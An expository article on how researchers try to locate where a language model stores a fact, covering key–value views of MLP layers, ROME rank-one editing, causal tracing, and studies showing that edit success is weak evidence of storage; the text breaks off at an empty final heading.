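# How to establish where a language model stores a fact

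## Facts, weights and the key–value picture of storage

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It stores what it has learned about the world in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed when people use the model. Knowledge localisation is the attempt to identify which weights hold a particular piece of knowledge. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, and it matters to people who want to know which weights to change to correct or delete one fact. Nobody writes facts into the weights by hand, and no index to them exists, so any claim that a model stores a fact in a given place is an inference from experiments. Researchers disagree about which experiments justify such claims.

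Most of these experiments represent a fact as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test for the triple, a researcher gives the model a prompt that contains the subject and the relation, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and measures the probability of "Seattle" as the next token. The form is convenient but a little narrow, partly because it has a direction. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), the source for much of what follows, reports that a model's association from the Space Needle to Seattle is separate from the one from Seattle to the Space Needle, so changing both takes two edits.

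### What a transformer layer does

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter OpenAI model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work, has 48 layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it:

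h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

In this scheme, components add to the stream without overwriting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives equations in which the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have written. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask which component contributed "Seattle".

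Attention moves information between positions. Its parallel units, called attention heads, each assign weights to the earlier tokens and use them to copy a transformed version of those tokens' vectors to the current position. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

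In the running example, GPT-2 splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le", and each position can draw only on its own token and those before it. The whole name is therefore first available at "le", where the later words "is in the city of" are not yet available. Any information the layers retrieve at that position is therefore about the Space Needle in general.

### Neurons as memories

The idea that MLPs hold facts grew out of a way of rewriting them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, split the MLP into its neurons, the entries of the long middle vector, and wrote its output as a sum:

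MLP(x) = f(x·k₁) v₁ + f(x·k₂) v₂ + … + b

Here x is the incoming vector, b is a constant bias, and f is the nonlinear function, which in that model is ReLU and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each neuron i has a key kᵢ, its row of the first weight matrix, and a value vᵢ, the vector it writes through the second matrix. The product x·kᵢ measures how well the input matches the key, and the better the match, the more of vᵢ the neuron adds to the residual stream. Many newer models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron has two input directions and its coefficient is a product of the two matches. The output is still a weighted sum of the value vectors.

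To see what activates the keys, the team sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer and gave annotators the 25 training passages that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. In the lower layers these were mostly surface patterns, such as text ending in "substitutes", and in the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. The researchers projected each value onto the vocabulary and compared its top token with the token that followed the key's most activating passage. The two almost never matched in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers they matched in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with a chance rate of 0.0004%.

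These results support the view that neurons detect patterns and each shift the prediction slightly. They fall far short of showing that each fact has its own neuron. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. A pattern such as "television shows" is also a topic rather than a subject–relation–object triple.

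### A whole matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues used the words "key" and "value" differently, as they noted. They looked only at the second matrix of the MLP, W, which projects the long middle vector back down. A key k is the pattern of activity across all the neurons at the last token of a subject, and the value is the vector Wk that the matrix outputs. Each neuron is therefore one coordinate of every key, rather than a key or a value itself.

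In the older usage, there are as many key–value pairs as neurons. In the newer usage, the matrix can store any number of pairs, with some loss of accuracy, and each pair is spread over the whole matrix. The two usages would coincide if the Space Needle activated exactly one neuron. Because hundreds of neurons are active at a time, a claim that "the key for the Space Needle is at layer 17" is unclear unless the writer says which usage is meant.

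The simplest matrix memory is a sum of outer products, one for each fact. Take two facts, the Space Needle with Seattle and the Colosseum with Rome, and store them as

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ, with k₁ = (1, 0) and k₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

Both keys have length one, and they overlap: k₁·k₂ = 0.6. Reading the memory with the Space Needle's key gives

Wk₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) = v₁ + 0.6v₂

so the answer arrives with more than half a dose of Rome mixed in. Let v₁ = (1, 2) and v₂ = (2, 1), numbers invented for the purpose. The matrix then has the rows (2.2, 1.6) and (2.6, 0.8). Its top-left entry, 2.2, is 1 from the Seattle fact plus 1.2 from the Rome fact, and nothing in the number 2.2 reveals the split. The entry below it mixes the facts in the same way. (The second column contains only the Rome fact, because k₁ happens to have a zero there; keys in a real model rarely oblige.) Setting the top-left entry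 to zero would damage both facts. This is superposed storage: the facts are distinct as key–value pairs and share the same numbers.

The answer can still be right despite the contamination. The output (2.2, 2.6) has an inner product of 7.4 with the Seattle vector and 7.0 with the Rome vector, so Seattle still scores slightly higher. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this criterion to define storage in *MLPs are Hebbians*. A network stores a set of facts if, for every key, the right value scores higher than every other value. They call the gap between the right value's score and another value's score the margin, and split it into a signal from the fact itself and cross-talk from all the others. A margin just above zero turned out to be too small inside a transformer, because attention delivers slightly noisy keys. The cross-talk almost vanishes when the keys are nearly orthogonal, a case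 that *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) analyzes.

Garcia and colleagues also give a reason to expect superposition in real models. Language models appear to store facts at close to the highest rate that information theory allows for their size, and schemes that give each fact its own neurons fall short of that rate. This efficiency argument doesn't rule out that some much-repeated facts have neurons that store almost nothing else.

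They also prove that, under a mild condition, any MLP can be written as an associative memory over any set of examples fed to it. If this rewriting is always possible, being able to describe a layer in key–value terms is no evidence that training put a particular fact there.

### The rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues assumed that training sets W so that WK is as close as possible to V, where the columns of K are all the keys and the columns of V are all the values. In the example, this gives a matrix with rows (1, 1.75) and (2, −0.25), which is better than the plain sum because it returns v₁ and v₂ exactly. Its second column mixes both facts, so the matrix recalls them exactly without storing them in separate entries. When there are more facts than dimensions in the key, exact recall of arbitrary facts is impossible and some interference must remain.

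Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), inserts a new pair (k∗, v∗) into such a matrix while disturbing the other pairs as little as possible:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

- W is the old matrix and Ŵ the new one.
- v∗ − Wk∗ is the error to repair, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix now returns.
- C = KKᵀ records which directions the existing keys use. The researchers estimated it from a sample of Wikipedia text.
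- C⁻¹k∗ is the new key, turned away from directions that other keys use heavily. It determines which inputs feel the edit: for any other key k the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk.
- The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that Ŵk∗ equals v∗ exactly.

The added term is an outer product of two vectors, which is a matrix of rank one, hence the name. Suppose we want to move the Space Needle to Paris, and the vector for Paris is (2, −1). With the two example keys, C⁻¹k₁ = (1, −0.75), the denominator is 1, and the edited matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 2). Reading it with k₁ now gives Paris. Although all four entries of the matrix have changed, reading it with k₂ still gives exactly (2, 1), the vector for Rome.

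In a real model, the editor first has to find k∗ and v∗. ROME computes k∗ by averaging the neuron activity at the last token of the subject over a set of texts that end in the subject's name, so the key represents the Space Needle but not the relation. v∗ encodes both the relation and the object. ROME finds it by optimisation, searching for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP outputs it, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". The search starts from the answer the editor wants and never reads out the vector that made the model answer "Seattle".

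### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit based on a second technique, causal tracing, which measures where in the running model information about the object becomes available. It involves running the model on the same prompt three times.

1. In the clean run the model processes "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the experimenter saves every internal vector and notes the probability of "Seattle".
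2. In the corrupted run the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors of the subject tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restored run the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but, at one chosen layer and position, puts the saved clean vector back, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual.

The indirect effect of that layer and position is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of these effects. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) includes a map for this prompt. Noise cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, and restoring the right internal states recovers part of it.

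Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, the average probability of the correct object fell from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restored vectors had strong effects in two regions. One was the last layers at the last token of the prompt, where the answer has to appear anyway. The other, which was unexpected, was the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where the effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points at layer 15. When the researchers restored only the MLP outputs in this region, the effect reached 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. For these two figures they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single MLP generally had almost no effect.

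A high score on the map applies to a vector and doesn't show which weights store the fact. The vector at layer 15 is the sum of everything written up to that point, so the weights responsible could lie in any earlier layer. Alternatively, the vector might carry only the subject's identity, and later layers might look up the fact. To test the second possibility, the researchers restored a clean vector while holding the MLPs at that position to their corrupted outputs. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of theirs, which suggests that the MLPs in between do the lookup.

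This led Meng and colleagues to the hypothesis that most later work either builds on or attacks. They proposed that the middle-layer MLPs recall stored properties of the subject while processing its last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum of this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, and edits do succeed at many layers that tracing does not single out.

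The same paper documents several exceptions to the averages. For the maker of Windows Media Player the decisive token is "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi". Results vary more in other models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran the procedure on 17 models and found the early-MLP pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families, but early attention had the larger effect in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. No single MLP layer there had an effect above roughly 0.03, but restoring MLPs 1 to 8 together scored 0.781, and adding the attention of layer 0 raised that to 0.943. Such a result supports attributing the effect to a block of layers, but not to any single layer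 within it.

### From subject to answer

Tracing shows where information is present. To follow how it travels, Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions in GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, and observed how this affected the answer (*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, 2023). Their three-step account is now the standard one.

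In the first step, enrichment, the vector at the last subject token accumulates information about the subject as it passes through the early and middle layers. The team projected this vector onto the vocabulary and counted how many of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the later layers, the share was close to half. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included Marvel, Stark and armor. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that position cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. In the second step, information about the relation moves from the relation's tokens to the last token of the prompt. Blocking that route lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. In the third step, extraction, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject vector. Blocking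 attention from the last token to the subject in those layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

Extraction does more than copy the attribute from the subject vector. The correct attribute ranked about 1,000th among all tokens on average in that vector, but first in the attention layer's output. In 30% of these cases in GPT-2, and 39% in GPT-J, the researchers could find the link from subject to attribute in an attention head's weights. So the study that did most to establish the role of early MLPs also found associations in attention heads, which remain a plausible alternative when a claim places a fact in an MLP. More recently, *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) lists findings that several mechanisms add up to produce one answer. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous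 Process*, found alternative sets of layers that can compute the same attribute.

### Holding, retrieving and expressing a fact

Hochman and colleagues also complain that "retrieval" has no settled definition in this literature. Distinguishing between holding, retrieving and expressing a fact removes much of the confusion. A model holds a fact if its weights contain the association, whether or not a given prompt brings it out. It retrieves the fact on a particular prompt if the object enters the residual stream during that run. It expresses the fact if it answers with the object, or with whatever the question format requires instead. A model could hold the Seattle fact but fail to retrieve it under an odd phrasing, or retrieve it but give the wrong letter in a multiple-choice test.

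Even strong models encode many facts that they cannot readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as encoded if a model can reproduce it when given the original Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, two of them with subject and object reversed. The frontier models tested, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Because the test is behavioural, it can show that a fact is somewhere in the weights but not where. The results also show that a wrong answer is poor evidence that a fact is absent. If a model stops answering "Seattle" after an experimenter disables some weights, the experimenter may have destroyed the association or only the means of retrieving it.

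Question format makes it harder to locate a fact. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for small sets of neurons and attention heads whose removal would lower accuracy on one fact in one question format. They found such sets throughout their experiments. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, removing a set lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%, and changed accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, by at most 8%. They conclude that models encode a fact separately for each task. A more cautious reading is that the removed components may only connect a shared association to one kind of question, since removing them would then have the same effect. On either reading, weights that matter for completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" may have little effect on whether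 the model picks Seattle from a list of four cities.

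## What a successful edit shows and leaves open

Suppose a researcher applies ROME to one MLP layer, and the model now completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". This shows that changing the layer can change the answer, but leaves open whether the layer held the Seattle association. Hase and colleagues list more than a dozen earlier studies that supported a claim about location in roughly this way, by changing a component and checking that the behaviour changed too.

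A successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems that the edited matrix stored the fact, partly because the rank-one formula makes any matrix, even one of random numbers, return the new value for the subject's key. The edit then works if the later layers produce "Paris" from that value, and ROME finds the value by searching for one that has this effect.

The old association can also survive the edit. Because the residual stream is a sum, other layers can keep adding the Seattle vector while the edited layer adds a larger Paris vector. If the stream gives Seattle a score of 7 and Paris a score of 0, and the edited layer adds 10 to Paris, the model outputs "Paris" even though all the weights that produced Seattle's score are still there.

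### Edits and tracing compared fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared edit success with causal tracing at each layer, averaging both over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them for individual facts, using GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 facts that it completes correctly. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true completion with a false one for the editor to insert. ROME edits to GPT-J usually target layer 6, a choice based on averaged tracing results. For many individual facts, however, the tracing effect peaks elsewhere, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20. If an edit works by replacing what a layer stores, edits at layer 6 should work best on facts with strong tracing effects there.

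The team edited each fact at layer 6 and, in separate runs, at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98. The tracing effect was also a fraction, the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers.

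At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then pooled the layers and measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each variable explained. The choice of layer alone gave an R² of 0.947 (1 would be perfect prediction), and adding the tracing effect raised it to 0.948.

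The R² of 0.947 needs careful interpretation. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variation is therefore the gap between layer 28 and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. Scores on paraphrased prompts had more room to vary, but tracing hardly helped there either, raising R² from 0.279 to 0.303.

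Several variations gave the same answer. To check whether most facts are so spread out that every edit hits part of them, the team looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these, tracing raised R² from 0.927 to 0.929. To check whether location matters more for deleting a fact than for overwriting it, the team used ROME to lower the probability of the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Tracing then raised R² from 0.857 to 0.858. Tracing helped most in an artificial task, in which the editor trains the model to give the true answer even when noise corrupts the subject, as it does in tracing. Even there, the largest gain was from 0.634 to 0.666.

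Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers contribute. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example consistent with this in *KnowledgeDebugger*. They projected GPT-2 XL's residual stream onto the vocabulary while the model completed "Elon Musk was born in". In the original model, a token hinting at South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. The model does not seem to produce the new answer the way it produced the old one. But this is a single example, and because ROME optimises the value it inserts to produce "Germany", that answer might appear early even if layer 17 had held the original fact.

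Tracing effects and editing success can still follow similar patterns across layers when averaged over many facts. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared the two across the layers of two diffusion models. In LLaDA, their rank correlation was 0.98. They matched less well in Dream, where tracing effects fell after the early-to-middle layers but editing success did not fall with them. Even a correlation of 0.98 is little evidence about any one fact, because both averages can peak in the same layers even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects there are no easier to edit.

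### Tracing can be wrong too

The mismatch between tracing results and edit success casts doubt on tracing as well as on editing. Tracing was the main evidence for where GPT-J stored each fact. If it often identified the wrong layer, edit success could depend on where a fact is stored and still not correlate with the tracing results.

There is some reason to distrust causal tracing at the level of single layers. Benz and colleagues traced the Space Needle fact in GPT-2 XL to layer 18 with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location led to layers 16, 12 and 20. These few prompts were hand-picked, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is. The result also depends on how many layers are restored at once. Hase and colleagues point out that with a ten-layer window,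 the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1–10, while the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1–5. A wide window therefore favours layer 5 over the layers before it.

Even if tracing is at fault, a successful edit doesn't show where the fact is stored. Edits worked at nearly every tested layer. If each edit worked because that layer stored the fact, nearly every layer must store nearly every fact, and success at layer 6 would still give no reason to single out layer 6.

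A cleaner test needs facts whose location the experimenter knows in advance. Without them, as *LACUNA* (2026) argues, checking one localisation method against another is circular. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted synthetic facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in a low-rank adapter, a small trainable addition to them. Their storage score almost perfectly identified which of the two held each fact, with an AUROC of 0.981 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then tried to make the model unlearn 36 of these facts. Changing the adapter worked better in 35 cases, so the set of weights that held the fact was the better one to change in only 17, about what chance would give. Poor localisation cannot explain this mismatch. However, the experiment concerns unlearning rather than rewriting, and planted facts may differ from facts learned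 in pretraining. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, also ran controlled tests of the assumption that changing specific parameters removes knowledge effectively, and concluded that it does not hold.

### The best edit at random heads

An edit might seem to work at only one site because nobody tried hard enough to make it work elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this with attention heads and truthfulness. The flaw they found in the reasoning also applies to the Space Needle example, but their numbers don't carry over directly, because truthfulness is a broad tendency across many answers.

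They started from an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B more truthful. It trains a simple classifier, or probe, on the output of each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and selects the 16 heads whose outputs best separate true answers from false ones. It then edits each selected head's output by adding a vector. The vector points from the head's average output for false answers towards its average for true ones. Editing these heads worked far better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and many of the random sets had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards this is good evidence, with the random sets serving as a control.

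But the edit and the selection drew on the same activations. A head where a probe performs poorly will also get a noisy edit vector, so the comparison favoured the selected heads. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit to each set of heads. They trained a rank-one change, restricted to the chosen heads, to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. Training this change at the selected heads worked about as well as training it at all the heads, but so, often, did training it at random heads.

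Wang and Veitch repeated the search with 24 randomly chosen single heads, one at a time, because sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom. Five of the 24 were as effective as the full training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The other 19 were less effective, so heads differ in how much control they offer, but the probes had not identified the ones that offer the most. The heads selected by probing kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch allow that these heads may be special in some narrower sense, but do not count the advantage as rigorous evidence of localisation.

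### How much should a successful edit change our minds?

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how probable a test result is if the storage claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

The odds of the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 makes the odds ten times higher, a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

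If rewrite scores are treated as success rates, a successful edit at layer 6 of GPT-J is weak evidence that the layer holds the edited fact. The edit would succeed 99% of the time if layer 6 held the fact, and about 96% of the time, the rate for edits at other layers, if layer 6 were just another layer. The ratio of these rates is about 1.03, so someone who gave the claim a 20% chance before the edit should give it about 20.5% after the edit succeeds.

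This is only an illustration, because a rewrite score measures how far the probability moved rather than how many edits worked, and nobody knows which of the other layers lacked each fact. Still, the figure for those layers is at least 96%, so on this reading the ratio could be even closer to 1.

With the same numbers, a failed edit would be more informative, with a ratio of 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. But edits can fail for reasons unrelated to storage. Layer 28 is probably an example, because it is the last layer and no later attention can carry a changed vector from the subject to the end of the prompt.

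### Matched control sites

A successful edit shows that the site can control the output, which may be enough for someone who only wants the model to answer "Paris". The best argument for treating edits as evidence of storage is that the ratio of the success rate at storage sites to the rate at other sites is low because the test is too easy, and that a harder test with proper controls could raise it. A matched control is another site of the same type and size, edited with the same procedure and optimisation effort. Its success rate estimates the ratio's denominator. With invented numbers, if true storage sites passed a harder test 60% of the time and matched controls 20%, the ratio would be 3, and a pass would raise the probability that a site stores the fact from 20% to 43%.

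Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) come closest to such a test in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They edited facts about athletes' sports, and facts from CounterFact, in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by fine-tuning only selected components. In one condition they fine-tuned "fact lookup" MLPs, which for the sports facts were those in the layers where probes on the model's activations rapidly improved at identifying the athlete's sport. In other conditions they chose components by causal tracing or at random, keeping the number of trainable parameters equal.

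On the prompt format used in training, the selections did about equally well, as the GPT-J results suggested they would. They differed on harder tests. When the researchers gave individual athletes new sports and then asked multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport more often than the others, by a margin of over 40%. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the supposedly overwritten knowledge came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs.

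This is better evidence than a changed answer, but it has limits. The researchers tuned learning rates for the lookup, tracing and whole-model edits, but for the random selections they reused rates from the first two. In a related task, unlearning which athletes play basketball, the model with randomly selected components still gave the right sport 95% of the time on the trained prompt. A control that fails even this easy test may only have needed a different learning rate, and Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that a large advantage can disappear once the controls get their best edit. Training the whole model was also effective, reducing multiple-choice accuracy on the basketball facts to 20%, compared with 11% for the lookup MLPs and 85% for the tracing-based selection.

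The sites were also very large. In one CounterFact comparison, the lookup selection contained 1.13 billion parameters, and the team edited 16 or 64 facts at a time. A good result can support a claim about the role of a band of layers, but not that any one layer holds the Space Needle fact.

An edit may also generalise because it is made early in the model. For the sports facts in Gemma-7B, the lookup MLPs were in layers 2–7, before most of the computation that turns a subject into an answer. An edit that early can affect answers to many question formats because later layers receive its output, whether or not the original association was stored there. To separate the effect of depth from that of storage, the control sites would have to be at a similar depth and have their own tuned learning rates. If edits at the candidate site still generalised better than edits at the control sites, that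 would be some evidence that the site stores the fact, though how strong would depend on how often true storage sites pass the same test.

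## Stating the storage claim and its rivals

The claim "GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle in its middle layers" is hard to refute. If disabling layer 17 leaves the answer unchanged, a defender can point to layer 16. If disabling layer 16 makes the model fail on only one phrasing of the question, the defender can blame the wording. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes two requirements from the philosophy of science that rule out such defenses. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that it makes predictions that could fail. It should also be hard to vary, meaning that any change made to fit a contrary result adds more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies.

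A refutable version of the claim might read as follows (the thresholds are invented):

> In GPT-2 XL, a rank-one part of the second MLP matrix at layer 17 is the only place that stores the fact (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Removing this part lowers the probability of the right answer by at least 80% on 20 listed questions in four formats. For 50 other facts, ten of them about the Space Needle, the drop is less than 10%. Removing an equally large part at any of 20 matched control sites lowers the probability of "Seattle" by less than 20%.

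### What to fix in advance

The list of questions matters because a model can fail a question for reasons unrelated to the site. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two versions of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the same invented capitals, always written as "The capital of X is Y". One version had earlier seen other capitals in five forms, such as questions and dialogues, and the other had seen them only as statements. Both completed the statement correctly for over 99% of the new capitals. Given the list prompt "- Capital of X:", the first version was correct for 97.7% and the second for none. The second version had still learned the facts. Its accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0 to 96.3% when the researchers gave it the internal state that the statement prompt produces just before the answer. Someone who tested only the list prompt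 would have wrongly concluded that this version hadn't learned the capitals.

The type of site is itself a guess. In the two-fact matrix described earlier, one outer product holds the Rome fact, but no single entry does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and checking it against larger and smaller units. The claim also needs to limit the size of the site, because a large enough site, such as the whole model, makes it trivially true.

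Researchers should choose the comparison sites and the measure before seeing results, because reasonable choices can give opposite answers. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons than replacing their activity with values from other inputs. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports more generally that evidence about circuits, the sets of components behind a behaviour, does not hold when researchers switch from one defensible analysis to another.

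### Three meanings of "localised"

Some of the disagreement about whether facts are localised comes from using one word for three properties:

- A fact is localised in the representational sense if a researcher can read it reliably from a few units, for example with a probe.
- It is localised in the causal sense if intervening on a few units changes how the model expresses it.
- It is localised in the editable sense if an update confined to a small region of the weights can change it without disturbing other behaviour.

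Evidence for one of these claims does not establish another. A probe can read information that the model barely uses. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, then asked them to explain their answers. In Llama-3.2-3B, a fitted linear model recovered the differences between cues from the activations almost perfectly (R² of 0.955). Yet erasing the corresponding direction shifted Llama's prediction for the start of its explanation by only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. The GPT-J results of Hase and colleagues undercut the inference from a layer's causal role to its editability. The reverse inference also fails, because an edit at one layer can override other layers.

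A storage claim is about what a model's weights already hold. Readability and causal control usually concern activations, which exist only while the model runs, and editability concerns what the weights could be made to hold. Each of these three properties is evidence of storage only with a further assumption about how the weights produce the result, and that assumption may be false.

### The rivals

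A routing component affects whether the model expresses the fact but does not hold the fact's content. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Parameters to Answers* that an internal state can influence an answer by carrying the knowledge or by steering later layers towards it, and that an effect on the answer does not show which of these happened.

The site might instead store information about the subject in general, not just the one fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) found early-layer neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that, when suppressed, made the model unable to recall facts about a single entity. It found weaker evidence in six other models. This possibility is a particular problem for claims about the last subject token, where the key leaves out the relation and the value may contain the tower's height and age as well as its city. To claim that the site stores the one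 fact, a researcher has to separate the part of the value that encodes Seattle from the rest.

A fact stored in several copies is easy to confuse with a fact spread over many layers. Any one copy is enough to produce the answer, whereas the model has to combine several layers to recover a fact that is spread out. Hochman and colleagues argue for both. They describe alternative paths to an attribute, each with several necessary steps in layers that need not be adjacent. They caution that the model may not use the spare paths in an ordinary run.

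The last rival claim is that the model has a separate store for each question format, as Elhelo and colleagues proposed. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern even among rephrasings. It used three methods to identify the neurons behind an answer, and for 77% of facts in LLaMA3-8B, each method picked largely different neurons for different phrasings. For these facts, erasing the neurons for one phrasing rarely affected the others, with a generalisation score of 0.04, against 0.30 for the remaining facts. Jang and colleagues' experiment instead fits a shared store that the model learns to reach from each kind of question, because copying a state from a format that worked into one that failed made the failing format work.

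The table lists what each hypothesis predicts for the tests in later sections, assuming the fact is stored only at the claimed site. The predictions follow from the definitions, and a real site could match more than one column.

| Test | Storage claim | Routing component | Subject store | Several copies | Store per format | Spread over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dating the learning | Site changes as the model learns this fact | Site may change earlier, as the model learns the kind of question | Site changes with any new fact about the subject | Several sites change, perhaps at different times | Site changes as the model learns the fact in one format | Many layers change a little |
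| Tracing to training data | Texts stating the fact shape the site | Texts with similar questions about other subjects | All texts about the subject | Texts stating the fact shape several sites | Texts stating the fact in one format | Texts stating the fact shape many layers weakly |
| Decomposing the weights | One part turns the subject into "Seattle" | Part writes a signal without the city | Part writes many attributes, or only an identity | Similar parts elsewhere | Part active in one format | Several weak parts |
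| Removing the site | Only this fact goes, in every format | Other facts on the same route go too | Other facts about the subject go too | Little changes | Fact goes in one format | Recall weakens or fails |
| Supplying only the site's contribution | Recall returns | Returns only if the content is intact elsewhere | Other facts about the subject return too | Returns, as it does from other sites | Returns in one format | Returns partly or not at all |
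| Swapping in the site's state from a Colosseum prompt | "Rome", with other attributes unchanged | "Rome", or still "Seattle" if the state marks only the kind of question | "Rome", and the Colosseum's other attributes | Often still "Seattle" | "Rome" in one format | A partial shift to "Rome" |
| Searching for copies | None | Content turns up elsewhere | Another site extracts the city | Other sufficient sites | Sites for other formats | Other sites, none sufficient alone |
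| Further reasoning | Answers that depend on the city follow changes at the site | Only if reasoning uses the same route | Answers that depend on any attribute follow | Answers may not change | Only if reasoning uses this format's store | Answers follow partly |

If a researcher removes the site and asks only where the Space Needle is, the storage claim predicts failure, but so do the routing component, the subject store and the store per format. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026), zeroing either a memory's contents or the router that selects them drove recall of facts close to zero. A researcher can distinguish the storage claim from a subject store by also asking about the tower's height, and from a store per format by asking questions in other formats.

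### Validation and identification

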